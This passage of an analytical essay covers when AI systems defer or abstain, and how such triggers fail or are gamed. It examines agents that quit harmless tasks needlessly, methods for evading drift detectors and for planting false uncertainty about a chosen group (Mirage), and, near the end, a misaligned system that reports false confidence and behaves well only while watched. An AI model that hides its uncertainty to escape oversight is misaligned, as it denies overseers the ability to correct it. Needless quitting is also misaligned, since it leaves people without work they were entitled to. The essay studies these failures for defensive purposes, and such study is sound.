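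### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate trigger can waste most of the time spent responding to it if few decisions fall under a changed rule. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 does, and the trigger fires on 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. In a million decisions, it fires correctly on 95 of the 100 that fall under a changed rule and wrongly on 9,999 of the other 999,900. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

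Catching all 100 would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. A second trigger with the same accuracy would raise the share to 47 per cent if it checked every alarm and its mistakes were independent of the first one's. However, two triggers that use the same inputs tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

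At the lender's prices, the alarms cost about €2 million in needless reviews and delay, and prevent 95 errors that would have cost €180,500 in total. The alarms would save money only if each error cost more than about €21,000.

This calculation treats each alarm as affecting only one decision. If an officer reviewing a real alarm works out that the law has changed, the lender can correct every later decision of that kind. The lender would have to review about 106 alarms on average to reach the first real one, at a cost of roughly €21,000, which is cheap if the new law will affect applicants for years. But the officer would have to recognise the real alarm after about a hundred false ones.

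If the change affects 1 decision in 10, 91 per cent of the same trigger's alarms are correct. So the lender can't tell from the trigger's accuracy alone whether its alarms deserve attention. It also needs an idea of how common the affected cases are, and just after a change it has none.

### When every machine asks at once

Reviewers can be scarce as well as expensive. Suppose 1,000 machines each ask for help every 100 minutes and an answer takes 2 minutes. That makes 10 requests a minute, which keeps 20 reviewers busy on average. Because requests arrive irregularly, the company employs 25, and a machine waits an average of about 5 seconds for a free reviewer.

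Now a change makes every machine ask for help after 8 minutes of work, and each request takes an operator 2 minutes. If no machine had to wait, each would ask every 10 minutes and keep 200 operators busy in total. The 25 on duty can answer only 12.5 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 machines gets help once every 80 minutes. In that time it works for 8 minutes, waits for 70 and is helped for 2, so about 900 machines are idle at any moment.

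Companies can plan for ordinary requests for help because machines run into trouble mostly independently of one another. A rule change affects all of them at once, so requests jump when help matters most.

Something like this happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

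Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until it gets an answer. The first signals failed around noon and caused little trouble, but from about 5 pm cars sent far more requests than usual, and some waited at dark junctions for a reply. At about 5.55 pm the company suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of those stops were due to heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals.

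It is unclear how close the company usually runs to its limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each answer took two minutes, as in the example, they could answer each car once every 86 minutes. But real answers may take much less time, and the rate of requests is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but that he said none disclosed how often its workers intervene.

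The cars correctly detected something unusual and requested confirmation, but the rule for sending requests didn't account for how many were already waiting. Waymo set up these confirmation checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

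That fits the cost formula, in which a longer wait raises the threshold for asking. It was also fairly safe, because the cars already had the right rule for dark signals. If a fleet's rule had become wrong, asking less would lead it to make the mistake more often, so a company should let its machines ask less only after someone has checked what they will do without an answer. A company can suspend the service without that check, but this leaves passengers without a ride.

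### What quitting cost twelve language models

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, measured how much usefulness language-model agents lose by being cautious. They gave 12 models 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, e-mail and smart locks, all simulated by another language model. Each instruction was well meant but omitted important information. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all his bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

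Every model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting. The second told the agent it could quit at any time. The third told it it had to quit in certain situations, for example if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible next actions. On the bitcoin task, an agent with the first set sent the money to the first address. With the second set, it noted the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the third, it stopped and asked which address the user meant.

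A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, permission to quit raised safety by 0.17, while the strict instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results varied widely between models, as these six show.

| Model, with strict instructions | Tasks it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
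| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness on average, while the six open models, most of which rarely quit, gained about 0.04. The overall average loss of 0.03 therefore understates the loss for the models that followed the instruction.

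A model can abandon 72 per cent of its tasks and remain as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues explain this by saying that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. That is plausible, since Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 1.05 out of 3 for helpfulness without the option to quit. But every task in the benchmark they chose has a gap and a possible danger, so the agents had hardly any chance to quit needlessly. In everyday use, most requests are harmless. If 1 task in 100 were dangerous and the agent also quit 5 per cent of the others, it would abandon about five harmless tasks for every dangerous one it met.

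The experiment also lacks a control group that received the safety advice without the option to quit. The strict instructions combine that option with a good deal of advice, so some of the gain may come from agents that took more care and finished the task. The scoring also favours quitting, because any run without a risky action gets full marks for safety, including one where the agent quits at once. The result is good evidence that a few sentences of instruction can make a capable model stop more often, but weaker evidence about how much those stops would reduce its usefulness to an ordinary user.

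### Slower driving, and how to win back the speed

Fallback policies also reduce performance. The delivery robot in Jäger and colleagues' study stays under its safe controller for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch, so with one switch a minute it would spend at least a fifth of its time under that controller. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), Zhou, Gao and colleagues measured the performance loss in a Simplex system, where a safe controller overrides a learned one, and then tried to reduce it.

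A neural network was trained to drive a simulated car at 8 m/s along the middle of its lane. The car's dynamics were then changed by removing all friction from one stretch of a roundabout, as if the road had iced over. With the network alone in control, the car kept up its speed but slid out of the lane and stayed out. The safety controller brought the car back, but the drive was much slower and less even.

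| Driver | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from mid-lane | Time for the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no ice | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m | 11.9 s |
| Network, ice | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 12.6 s |
| Network with safety controller, ice | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 13.6 s |
| Simple repair, ice | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 13.2 s |
| Repair close to the original, ice | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 12.4 s |

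The simple repair is to record drives in which the safety controller steps in where needed, then train the network to copy every action in them. After five rounds, the safety controller no longer had to intervene. (Phan and colleagues had found that training on corrected actions failed, but their controller learned from rewards, while the network here learned by imitation.) But the network also copies the safety controller's caution, so the car stays slow.

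The better repair starts from those safe drives and changes them step by step towards what the original network would have done, without letting the car break the safety requirement. It then trains the network on the improved drives. This recovered most of the lost speed. When the researchers removed the ice, the car with the simple repair cut across the inner edge of its lane because it had learned to steer inward at that spot, while the car with the better repair stayed in its lane. A repair that changes the network's behaviour as little as possible is therefore also better when the old rules may return.

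The safety controller is also slow, which the table doesn't show. It took 0.39 seconds on average to work out what to do, compared with 0.0003 seconds for the repaired network, and the car needs a new command every 0.03 seconds. A simulation can pause until the controller finishes, but a real car would need a faster method.

Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what interventions can cost. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the extra cost over H steps is at most

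ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2,

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that the safety controller steps in at least once, twice and three times. They conclude that the cost can grow with the square of H. But a run of H steps can't cost much more than H in total, and with 400 steps the last term alone exceeds that once ε₃ is above about 0.5 per cent. The limit is informative only where repeated interventions are very rare, and the measured speeds are better evidence of the loss.

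Classifiers can regain coverage in a similar way, by learning from some of the cases they abstain on. In *ASPEST*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, where its accuracy fell from 99 to 25 per cent. To be right on 90 per cent of its answers, it had to abstain on nearly every photograph. After training on 1,000 photographs labelled by people, it reached 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent coverage. People had to label only about 5 per cent of the 26,000 photographs, including both the training examples and the cases on which the network still abstained.

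The gain was smaller for a model that classified product reviews, which with 500 labels reached only 38 per cent coverage at a target of 80 per cent accuracy. These tests also involve input shifts. The method would help less after a rule change, because it collects labels where the network is least certain.

### Who pays

The lender pays for errors and needless reviews, while applicants lose time waiting. If the lender leaves that time out of its calculation, its threshold drops from 10 to 5 per cent, and reviewing 200 or 400 of the old files costs it the same €44,400. But reviewing 400 makes applicants wait 4,000 hours longer in total.

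In San Francisco, Waymo's stalled cars affected some people who had no dealings with the company. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, including at least two that emergency crews moved. (SFCTA also writes of more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.) A company that sets its trigger by its own costs has no reason to count such delays unless a regulator or a court makes it pay for them.

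The burden can also differ between groups of users. Sargeant and colleagues objected that withholding uncertain predictions sends more people from poorly documented groups into a slower process. Averages can hide both this unequal burden and a difference in accuracy between groups, as in this invented example.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Passed to an officer | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
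| Decided by the classifier | 810 | 60 |
| Errors among those decisions | 16 (2%) | 6 (10%) |

The lender's overall coverage is 87 per cent and its selective risk is 2.5 per cent, but the results are worse for the small group. Its members are four times as likely as members of the large group to wait for a review, and the classifier is five times as likely to be wrong when it does decide their case. At 20 hours per review, the average delay is 8 hours in the small group and 2 in the large one.

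Moving the threshold for the small group doesn't solve this, because a looser one reduces waiting but adds errors, and a stricter one adds waiting and may not even improve accuracy. If all six errors were among the 30 files the classifier was most confident about, answering only those 30 would double the group's selective risk to 20 per cent. To reduce both waiting and errors, the lender needs more data on the group or quicker reviews. It also has to report coverage and selective risk for each group separately, or it won't find the problem.

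A new law can suddenly create such a group. Applicants with steady jobs but unaffordable repayments may have nothing else in common, and no one would have thought to count them separately before the law changed. The classifier decides their cases with high confidence and without delay, so they account for a very large share of the errors but little of the waiting.

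## How can these policies be gamed?

Nobody in the lender's examples has so far tried to mislead the trigger, but several parties could have a motive to. A rival may gain if the lender's officers are overloaded, applicants gain by looking more creditworthy than they are, and the lender itself may want an excuse to turn some people away. Training can also distort a learner's trigger without anyone intending it.

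### Flooding the reviewers

Anyone who can make the trigger fire can use up the reviewers' time. Suppose the lender's officers can review 50 files a day and the trigger normally sends them 30. An attacker then submits 60 fake applications a day, each odd enough to need a review. The backlog grows by 40 files a day, and after 20 working days an honest applicant waits behind 800 files, or 16 days of work. This delay occurs even if the lender decides every case correctly. If the lender relaxes the trigger to clear the backlog, doubtful applications get through.

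*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Lorenz and others of attacks on systems that fall back when they can't certify an answer. An attacker can corrupt the training data so that the model falls back for many inputs, or add a hidden signal to the inputs themselves. Either way, the system becomes less available or depends more on expensive human work.

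The theory of abstention mostly leaves out the cost of reviews that an attacker triggers. For example, Yu and Blanchard's guarantee for streams doesn't count abstentions on inserted cases against the learner, but a lender has to pay for those reviews. The lender can limit this cost by verifying an applicant's identity before starting a review, or by capping how many reviews any one source can trigger, though a cap also delays honest applicants who share a source with the attacker.

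### Changing too slowly to notice

An outsider may instead want to keep the trigger from firing. Many drift detectors compare two windows of recent cases, such as this month's and last month's. Suppose 2 per cent of the lender's monthly applications name a newly founded employer, and its detector raises an alarm if that share rises by 2 percentage points from one month to the next. A fraud ring that uses invented employers to add half a point a month would not set off the alarm.

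| Months since the fraud began | Share | Rise over the previous month | Rise over the average of all earlier months | Rise over the month before the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0, alarm |
| 7 | 5.5% | 0.5 | 2.0, alarm | 3.5 |
| 20 | 12.0% | 0.5 | 5.25 | 10.0 |

The detector that compares neighbouring months never fires, even though the share is six times its old level after 20 months. A detector that compares the present with a fixed early period fires after about four months. One whose reference period keeps growing takes about seven, because the fraud gradually enters the average.

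With a fixed reference, legitimate changes add up too, which is why Solozobov's monitors stayed in alarm for years. The lender eventually has to choose a new reference period, and each new one gives the fraud ring another allowance of almost 2 points. Staff should therefore check a random sample of files from the new period before adopting it as the reference.

Slow drift escapes detection only because data are limited and the detector has to tolerate some noise. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies the changes that escape even with unlimited data. A detector that compares two neighbouring windows of equal length misses exactly the changes that repeat once per window length. If the fraud ring is active only in the first ten days of each 30-day cycle, every 30-day window contains the same amount of fraud. A detector that compares against a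 fixed reference also misses this pattern if the reference happens to have the same average.

They tested the result on artificial streams of 1,000 cases with windows of 100. A repeating change went undetected both when neighbouring windows were compared and when the fixed reference was 100 cases, but a fixed reference of 150 cases detected it. The lender can therefore run several detectors with different window lengths, so that a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. The blind spot can also be useful. In a water network where demand follows a weekly cycle, Hinder and colleagues found that detectors with one-week windows did not react to weekends and mainly detected a leak.

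One variant of the Drift Detection Method reacts faster to gradual change but loses sensitivity to sudden change, according to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020). *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out the more general weakness that most detectors treat change as independent of the classifier in use. Fraudsters, however, choose their changes according to what the classifier accepts. For instance, if a detector counts only cases near the decision boundary, they have a reason to forge files far from it.

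### Applicants who adjust their files

Most applicants just want a loan and have no interest in the detector. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) ask whether a decision maker's option to abstain makes it more or less worthwhile for applicants to misrepresent themselves. They model this as a game in which the decision maker moves first.

1. The lender announces which scores it will accept, which it will refuse, and on which it will abstain.
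2. Each applicant, knowing these rules, may change the score the lender observes. The change doesn't affect whether the applicant is really qualified.
3. An applicant gains 1 from an acceptance and nothing from a refusal or an abstention, and pays γ times the square of the change in score.
4. The lender loses 1 for each wrong decision and c for each abstention.

In the worked case, true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and everyone above zero is qualified. The lender abstains on scores between −T and T. Nobody changes their score by more than K = 1/√γ, because the cost of a larger change would exceed the gain.

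Suppose that K = 1 and c = 0.2. If the lender can't abstain, everyone with a true score between −1 and 0, a quarter of all applicants, moves up to 0 and gets a loan, so the lender's average loss is 0.25. If the lender can abstain, its best choice is T = 1. Unqualified applicants would then have to move by more than 1, so none of them tries. The lender abstains on those between −1 and 0, which lowers its loss to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

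The table shows how much unqualified people change their scores, averaged over all applicants, when the lender chooses T to minimise its own loss.

| Largest affordable change, K | No abstention | Abstention costs less than 0.5 | Abstention costs more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.50 to 1.50 |

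The option to abstain always reduces manipulation when K is at most 2, where manipulation is difficult. When K is between 2 and 4, abstention can reduce or increase manipulation. According to the formulas, the turning point is about 2.8 if the penalty for abstaining is low and 2.3 if it is high. Above 4, everyone can reach any threshold, so abstention leaves manipulation unchanged or increases it. At K = 3 with a low penalty, only half of the unqualified people still manipulate their scores, but each has to exaggerate more, and average exaggeration rises.

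Having the option to abstain never hurts the lender itself if it uses the option optimally, because it could always choose not to abstain. Alkarmi and colleagues also show that a lender who expects manipulation shouldn't simply abstain less. In simulations where the score was a noisy guide to who was qualified, the best threshold was consistently higher with strategic applicants than with honest ones.

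Some of this gain comes at the expense of honest people. With K = 1, qualified applicants with true scores between 0 and 1 used to get a loan without inflating their scores. Now they have to inflate them to 1, at an average cost of a third of what the loan is worth to them. In the model, applicants get nothing when the lender abstains. If abstention instead leads to a review by an officer who can still grant the loan, a qualified applicant might wait for the review, and an unqualified one might hope to mislead the officer. The analysis also uses only one score, assumes everyone faces the same costs, and leaves out people who respond by actually improving their finances.

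This behaviour amounts to a rule change for the classifier. Before applicants learned the rules, a person who scored just above zero was qualified. Now, without abstention, almost everyone who scores exactly zero is unqualified. In the model they all stop at the same number, so a monitor on the inputs could detect the cluster, but real applicants are unlikely to be so uniform.

### Refusing people by calling them uncertain

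The lender may also want to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. Rabanser and colleagues describe how it could label them "uncertain" and send them into a long, demanding review until many give up. A regulator who only counts refusals would not detect this.

An operator can use a method called Mirage to make a classifier uncertain about a chosen group of people. The operator first trains an ordinary classifier, then continues training it as usual for everyone else while pushing its scores for the chosen group towards a fixed target. With C possible answers, the target is ε + (1 − ε)/C for the right answer and (1 − ε)/C for each wrong one. For two answers and ε = 0.2, that is 60 per cent for the right answer and 40 per cent for the wrong one. The classifier still picks the right answer, so auditing its accuracy reveals no change, but a policy that abstains or defers below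 90 per cent confidence will do so for the whole group.

| Task and targeted group | Accuracy in the group, before and after | Average calibration error, before and after | Error in the targeted confidence range, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under 35, credit score below 600, loan for home improvement | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 76.3%, 76.3% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9.2 points |
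| Age from a photograph: white men | 61.7%, 61.8% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 32.9 points |

The manipulation shows up as calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy. Suppose an auditor finds 60 files on which the classifier reports about 60 per cent confidence. Forty are truly uncertain, and the classifier gets 24 of them right. The other 20 belong to the targeted group, and it gets 19 right. Its accuracy on all 60 files is about 72 per cent, 12 points above its reported confidence.

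Confidential Guardian lets an auditor run this check without trusting the lender or seeing its model. The auditor supplies files with known correct answers, and the lender commits to one model, which it can't swap afterwards. The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proof shows that the confidence scores came from that model and whether the calibration error in every confidence range is below a public limit. Proving only that the scores came from the model would not be enough, because the model itself can contain the artificial uncertainty.

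The proof took 0.42 seconds per file for the loan model on a laptop, so 1,000 files would take seven minutes. The researchers put it at 333 seconds per photograph for the model that estimates age, so 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days.

The check relies on the auditor's files including enough people from the targeted group. That group made up only 2.2 per cent of the loan data, so a random 1,000 files would contain about 22. Detection became steadily less reliable as the researchers removed more of the group from the reference data. An operator can also lower confidence only slightly, which is harder to detect, but the trigger then separates the group less cleanly from everyone else.

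The check also assumes that the model was well calibrated to begin with. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a failed audit justifies an investigation but doesn't prove intent. A rule change makes this problem worse. In the earlier example, the new law left the lender's classifier about 17 points overconfident on its most confident files, so an honest lender with an outdated classifier would fail by more than the dishonest one in the loan experiment. The auditor could tell the two lenders apart by the direction of the gap, since Mirage makes a classifier underconfident and the new law makes it overconfident. But if the auditor's answers predate the law, the outdated classifier would pass.

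### When guessing pays

The scores a learner receives in training can distort its trigger even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns r and an error earns −w. If the learner's chance of being right is p, guessing earns p − (1 − p)w on average. This exceeds r when

p > (r + w)/(1 + w).

| Reward for abstaining, r | Penalty for an error, w | Guess when the chance of being right exceeds |
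|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | Never |

If the reward for abstaining (r) and the penalty for errors (w) are both zero, a learner gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. If r is 0.9 and errors carry no penalty, a learner that is right 80 per cent of the time on every question earns more by answering none of them. A learner that improves from 50 to 85 per cent also earns nothing extra, because abstaining still earns more than answering.

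Most tests of language models use the scoring in the first row of the table, where a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring causes much of the confident falsehood that survives training. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, although the second made 36 errors and the first made none. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the second would score 28 and the first would still score 60.

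They asked one leading open model for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, among them GPQA, SWE-bench and MATH. It adds that human raters, whose preferences also shape training, often favour confident answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for falsehoods won't change much while the main ones still reward guessing, so the main ones need new scoring. (The points for useful questions in HiL-Bench's training experiment apply the same idea to asking for help.)

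Hedged wording is a poor substitute for abstention. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 per cent against 40 per cent), but hedging predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. When a question left out what it referred to, the models stated an assumption or noted the gap in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

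A model's internal probabilities are more useful. Plaut reports a study of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained further for conversation were badly calibrated, unlike their base models, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated. But in both types, answers given a higher probability were more likely to be right, especially in more capable models. A model that gives 90 per cent to all its right answers and 80 per cent to all its wrong ones is miscalibrated, yet a threshold of 85 per cent would separate them perfectly. The further training distorts the probabilities, but designers can still recover some of the evidence a trigger needs by setting the threshold on labelled cases.

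### When silence pays

Several groups have trained models with rewards for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the balance between accuracy and false statements. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a similar fixed reward, above 0 and at most 1, for a model that can stop partway through an answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the reward is higher for questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong, and it falls if the model starts to refuse too much. The need for this correction suggests that a fixed reward can be hard to get right.

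Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that a scoring rule can be right in theory and still ruin a model in training. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4.5 (w = 4.5) and abstaining scores 0 (r = 0). The model should then answer only when it is more than 82 per cent sure. If half the questions are easy for it (90 per cent right) and half are hard (20 per cent right), answering earns 0.45 on average on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. The model should therefore answer only the easy questions, but training may not lead it to do so.

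1. The model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points overall.
2. Training lowers its tendency to answer. Because the same parameters affect all questions, the tendency falls on the easy ones too.
3. As answers become rare, the model hardly ever experiences the reward for a correct one, and the training signal fades.
4. Developers usually add a penalty that holds the model close to its original behaviour. The pull from this penalty fades at the same rate, so it can't bring the answers back.

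Meanwhile the average score rises from well below zero to zero, which looks like progress.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions that it could answer, 94 to 97 per cent of which it got right when forced to answer. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the hard questions no longer contributed to the reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

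A common training shortcut, which compares several attempts at the same question and rescales their scores, can cause the opposite error. If only one attempt contains an answer, rescaling makes an error count the same whether the penalty w is 1 or 9. The threshold for answering then moves to 50 per cent, and the model learns to answer questions on which it should abstain.

Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question in training and report a confidence c. It earns a reward for being right, plus 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Designers apply the threshold only after training. With this method, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47 per cent to about 80, and its accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent.

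The experiments used one family of models and short factual questions, and the researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points. That condition is realistic, since at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models scored below zero on a 2025 knowledge test with a penalty of 1. A rule change could also create it by making many previously correct answers wrong. No experiment has tested it, but a learner that keeps training with penalties after such a change might stop answering altogether, even on cases that the change doesn't affect.

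### Would a misaligned system ask for help?

In all these cases, the learner isn't trying to mislead anyone, but a system whose goal differs from its designers' goal might. If it expects a supervisor to stop it, it can pursue its goal better by reporting high confidence and not asking for help. Plaut raises this objection to his own programme and accepts that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He replies that the method is meant for training a well-behaved system, not for catching hostile ones after deployment, though that training can continue during use. Designers would build the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, which would give it a reason of its own to ask.

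The coffee robot's incentive to ask depends on how sure it is of the owner's wishes. Suppose knocking the vase aside is worth 1 if the owner doesn't mind and −1 if she does, leaving it alone is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 0.1. If the robot thinks both answers are equally likely, knocking the vase aside is worth 0 on average. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, because the robot can leave the vase alone if she minds. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that she doesn't mind, acting is worth 0.98 and asking 0.89, so it doesn't ask. With these values, the incentive to ask disappears once the robot is more than 90 per cent sure that she doesn't mind.

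The reply therefore depends on keeping the agent uncertain about the right things. Training tends to remove uncertainty and sometimes leaves the agent confident in the wrong goal, as it did with the CoinRun agent that ran to the wall. A rule change raises the same difficulty, because an agent that was rightly sure of its old objective has no reason to ask about the new one. Plaut offers his group's mentor algorithm as an example of how such an agent could work. But that algorithm uses a fixed test of distance to decide when to ask, so the agent has no opportunity to misreport the result. The proof shows that asking at the right moments leads to good outcomes, but not that a trained network would report those moments honestly.

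It is also hard to tell from training whether an agent will keep asking for help once supervision ends. Plaut describes a deceptive agent as one that behaves well under supervision and badly outside it, and he treats the end of supervision as a shift in the agent's conditions. All the evidence from training comes from before that shift, so an agent that asks for help only while people are watching would look the same in training as one that always asks. Plaut's method was never meant for systems that are already hostile, so its failure against them is not an objection to it. But whether a habit of asking will survive the end of supervision remains open, and his programme treats that as a research question.

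If a system may be hostile, the trigger has to work without its cooperation. A Simplex monitor works this way because it doesn't use the learned controller's confidence. The lawyer's random checks also work this way if the system can't predict which decisions she will check. They are better at catching a long series of wrong loans than a single harmful act. If she checked one decision in a hundred, she would miss a single harmful act 99 times out of 100.
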